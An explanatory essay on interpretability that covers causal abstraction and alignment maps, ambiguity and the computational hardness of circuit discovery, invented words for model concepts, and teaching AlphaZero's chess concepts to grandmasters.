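An Anthropic experiment, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives some idea of what remains once the parts have names. It studies a far smaller model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper still takes the older view that MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, so it replaces them with 4,096 transcoder features. It then writes out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There are about 331 million, because everything communicates through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

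Some of these connections are accidental results of the crowding. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Many others do almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, but about 99 million connections remained. Even by a strict standard, the connections that improved the model's predictions outnumbered the original model's parameters.

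## Whether a correct name exists and can be found

When researchers count the neurons that people can name, they assume that each neuron has a correct name to find. Some theoretical results cast doubt on this. Depending on what counts as a match, a network can fit several explanations or even every explanation, and finding the simplest one may take impractically long. A neuron may also stand for a definite concept that people have no word for.

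### Testing an explanation by intervention

Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for a network to follow a particular algorithm. The explanation is a small program with named intermediate variables. It is correct if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

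answer = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

One algorithm for this task computes whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second pair matches (R), then checks whether L equals R. In a first run, on the items (A, A, B, C), L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". In a second run, on (D, E, F, F), L is false. Copying that value of L into the first run makes both L and R false, so the answer becomes "yes". If the network follows this algorithm, some part of its activations carries L, and patching that part from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

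The part that carries L doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Researchers can apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations h into another list of numbers of the same length. They swap the numbers assigned to L and convert the result back:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the numbers for L taken from the other run)

The swapped numbers are neuron activations if φ leaves h unchanged, and coordinates along directions if φ is a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The general definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any invertible function.

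### When every algorithm fits

That freedom makes the definition too weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly if five conditions hold:

- One could number all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
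- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps between values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use. The proof works because φ can memorise. Suppose a swap combines L from one input with everything else from another input that has a different value of L. No ordinary run produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation vector, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match with the algorithm then comes from φ, although the explanation attributes it to the network.

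This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the task with four items and tested different maps. With rotations, the accuracy for L and R fell substantially in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored them separately. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The same kind of map reached over 80% on a network with random weights, but stayed around 50% for an algorithm that merely copies the first item, probably because the map was too small.

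They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the ones about John and Mary. The algorithm checks which of two names is repeated and outputs the other. Nonlinear maps fitted it perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every earlier step too.

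The usual reply is to restrict the maps. With rotations, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model followed the model's own performance much more closely, as one would want from a method that measures the model. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but can't give a formal reason for it, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a practical reason: later parts of a system can easily read information that is available linearly. As of August 2025, the paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but they might miss nonlinear representations.

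Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear maps failed. If the maps had captured a real variable for "which name is repeated", they should have worked for any names.

Naming individual neurons places the strictest limit on φ, which must leave the activations unchanged. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions is not enough to locate a variable in the network, and that one must also assign each variable its own separate block of the network. This requirement makes a match harder to find but much more informative. In the tests on four items, using the neurons unchanged generally gave the lowest accuracy.

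### More than one correct explanation

Even with a fixed map, there may be several explanations. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. A four-neuron network can show how this happens. It receives two statements, p and q, and should answer "yes" if exactly one is true.

| Neuron | Active when | Adds to the score |
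|---|---|---|
| a | p is true and q is false | 1 |
| b | q is true and p is false | 1 |
| c | at least one is true | 1 |
| d | both are true | −1 |

The network answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six give the right answer on all four inputs when the other neurons are set to zero. Two of the six contain no smaller set that works, {a, b}, which checks for "p without q, or q without p", and {c, d}, which checks for "at least one, but not both". Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they carry out different computations.

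One can also describe each neuron by what its activity or its silence means. For example, d is silent when at least one fact is false. That gives four descriptions of each small circuit and eight in all, but the rewordings are harmless because they make the same predictions.

{a, b} and {c, d} are different explanations, and further experiments on the intact network show that both are incomplete. If the network relied on {a, b} alone, ablating a would cause errors, but the other three neurons still give every answer correctly. Ablating c causes no errors either. The network uses both methods at once, so the best explanation includes all four neurons. Much of the ambiguity comes from looking for the smallest circuit, and measuring completeness would have revealed it. A similar problem arises when sparse autoencoders learn different features from different starting weights, but in that case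 nobody can list all the alternatives.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

In the example, checking all 16 sets is easy. With 40 neurons there would be about a trillion. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method can avoid this kind of search. They analysed MLPs and treated each neuron as a unit. These are some of their results for a circuit that only has to work on known inputs:

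| What to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete |
| at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete |
| at most k neurons that carry one input's output over to others when patched | NP-complete |
| the number of small circuits that work | #P-complete |
| a circuit that works, plus one neuron it can't do without | fast |
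| neurons that are active on every input in one set and on none in another | fast |

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is fast, but nobody knows a method that always finds one fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Counting the solutions, as in a #P-complete problem, is at least as hard. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, even checking one candidate becomes hard. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods for five kinds of approximate solution.

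Testing neurons by deleting them one at a time can miss redundant ones and make unnecessary ones look essential. Suppose three neurons contribute 3, −3 and 1, and the model is right when the total is strictly between 0 and 2. Deleting the first, second or third neuron leaves a total of −2, 4 or 0, so all three look essential. But the third neuron alone gives a total of 1, so the model is still right without the other two.

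These worst-case results mean that no fast method is guaranteed to succeed on every network, if the standard belief about NP-complete problems is right. They do not show that the circuit for a particular task in Llama is hard to find. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The NP-complete searches can also be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well. Finally, naming one neuron doesn't require finding the smallest circuit around it.

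The search can be very fast if the circuit only has to work and contain one neuron it needs. To find such a circuit, one can put the neurons in any order and delete them from the front until the output changes. Restoring the last deleted neuron gives a circuit that works with that neuron and fails without it. Binary search can find this point without testing every deletion. Each test halves the remaining range, so the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B take about 19 forward passes. But the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and a different order may give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, often finds circuits of this kind, and that this explains why its results vary so much and can include superfluous parts.

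Finding neurons for an already defined concept is also easy, but that doesn't help with neurons that match no defined concept.

### Concepts without words

Some components may have a precise role that no existing word describes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people should invent words for machine concepts. They also think new words would make researchers more careful. Someone who calls a neuron the "sentiment neuron" may assume it tracks what people mean by sentiment. An invented label such as "sentiment-M" is a reminder that it probably tracks something different.

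One objection is that ordinary language can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too awkward to reuse and combine, just as it would be hard to discuss houseboats and courthouses without the word "house". Their claim is therefore more modest than their paper's title suggests, because a missing word makes a concept inconvenient to discuss but doesn't prevent people from understanding it.

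One way to invent a word is to add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only that token's vector. The training prompts contain the new word, and training makes the preferred replies more likely than the rejected ones. Because no other weights change, the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

One test used a new word to request varied answers from Google's Gemma model, which had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number. Ten purely random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied and greatly raised the chance of success.

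"Varied" is already an English word, so this experiment taught the model a human concept. Another experiment tried to get a concept from the model instead. Gemma rated its own replies, and a new word was trained to capture the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. Asking for an "extremely" good reply in this sense produced effusive text that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asking for one that was "extremely not" good lowered the rating to 3.2 and could produce a refusal, even for a tiramisu recipe. The word therefore revealed something about Gemma's standards, but ordinary English describes the result quite well.

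A follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to define the words they had learned. They trained a word for each of seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, such as flattery, wrong answers and short replies. They then replaced each word in the prompt with a definition or synonym based on the model's own answers, and measured how much of the behaviour remained:

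| Prompt contains | Average share of the intended change |
|---|---|
| the trained word | 92% |
| a long definition | 83% |
| the best synonym | 39% |
| the first synonym | 25% |

On average, then, a definition can be nearly as effective as the word itself, but some definitions did much worse. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the definition achieved only 32%, against 103% for the word. A stronger model wrote the definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and it may have picked up the behaviour from how Gemma answered rather than from what Gemma said about the word.

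The synonyms were sometimes strange, as when Gemma suggested "lack" for a word meaning "answer in one sentence". But asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

Some of the others may have a simpler explanation. Training started from the vector of an ordinary word, "accurate" for short replies and "single" for flattery and the use of "like". The suggested synonyms look like synonyms of these starting words. They included "exact" and "precise" for short replies, "unrivaled" and "unique" for flattery, and "solitary" and "lone" for "like". The model may have kept part of the starting word's meaning even as training changed the word's effect.

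These experiments show that a word can be useful before anyone can define it. But the researchers chose the behaviours and trained a new vector to produce them, so the results don't show that a particular neuron or direction represents a concept we have no word for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a better test because a program can contain knowledge that the best human players lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for concepts they had not specified in advance.

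Researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it considered and rejected. For each concept, they searched for a vector with as few nonzero entries as possible that had a higher dot product with the activations throughout the chosen line than throughout the rejected ones. They used positions where this difference held as examples of the concept.

Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in the example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. The requirements for this test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than activations from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining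 concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles without help, next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and last stages and never named or described the concepts to the players.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
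|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

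A more serious problem is that no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. Seeing the solutions may have taught the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely for players who are always looking for unusual ideas. They did make this comparison with the artificial student, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

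If the players did learn the concepts, they did so before anyone had named them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name even afterwards. They describe one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They describe another in terms of exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, but say it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. The score of the player who studied that concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

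Some of AlphaZero's knowledge does overlap with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, although it never saw a human game. Teaching by example is easier to check in chess than in language. We can test whether a player has learned something by seeing if they find AlphaZero's move, but there is often no equivalent test for an unnamed neuron in a language model.

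### Two difficult descriptions

The description "cat faces or car fronts" is short and might predict a neuron's activations very well. If the neuron responds to both and to nothing else, the description is correct, even though people dislike it because the two halves seem unrelated.

Cammarata's "V shape" would be a better description than "cat faces or car fronts" only if the neuron also responded to other V shapes. An invented word such as "catcar" would be shorter but would tell readers nothing new, since they would have to learn that it means the same thing. A new word is useful only if people can use it in many places or it points to something the old description missed.

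The neuron's effects matter too. If later neurons respond to its activation in the same way for cats and cars, it has one role in the computation despite its two triggers. If they use other information to distinguish cats from cars, a good description has to include both roles.

A table listing a neuron's activation for every possible input would make no errors, but it would be far too long to use. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a table for texts of just three tokens would have about 127 trillion rows. The model's own weights are a much shorter exact description, but few people would call either one an explanation. A table of only the texts somebody has tested would be shorter than the full table, but it would not predict the neuron's activation on new texts.

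A table of a network's input-output pairs can even satisfy a formal causal standard. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that such a table forms a causal model with two nodes, and that this model is a causal abstraction of the network. The model passes because it has no intermediate variables that could be wrong. Intervention tests therefore constrain an explanation only to the extent that it specifies intermediate steps.

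### Three standards for a name

One can ask a name to predict when a component is active, to predict what happens when someone changes it, or to be short. A description can do well on some of these and badly on others:

| Description | Predicts activations | Predicts effects | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete table of activations | perfectly | no | no |
| "cat faces or car fronts" | possibly very well | no | yes |
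| "promotes the token 'John'" | poorly | well | yes |
| "lowers confidence" | poorly | well | yes |

Predicting activations matters most for detecting a topic, and predicting effects matters most for steering or editing a model. Effects are also closest to what most people mean by a neuron's function, so they seem the best basis for a name when the standards conflict. But testing them takes the most work, and the results depend on the replacement activation and prompts a researcher uses.

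Brevity alone is worthless, since "text" is a very short description of what activates any neuron. It matters as a limit on the other two standards, because without it a table would always win. One way to combine brevity with accuracy is minimum description length, which Sutter and colleagues mention as one answer to the older dispute about how complex a probe should be:

total length = length of the description + length of the corrections it needs

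The neuron in the earlier example is active on 200 of 10,000 passages, and its description fits 400 passages, including 150 of those 200. Recording which passages are active takes about 1,414 bits without the description and about 833 bits with it, a saving of 581. If a ten-word description takes 110 bits to write down, the net saving is still about 471 bits. A list of the 200 passages saves nothing, because writing it takes as many bits as the corrections it replaces. An extra clause about exceptions is worth adding only if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to write.

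The calculation still depends on the language. A chess player can say "fork" where a beginner needs a sentence, so the player's description is shorter. The total also counts every error equally, whether or not the activation affects what the model does.
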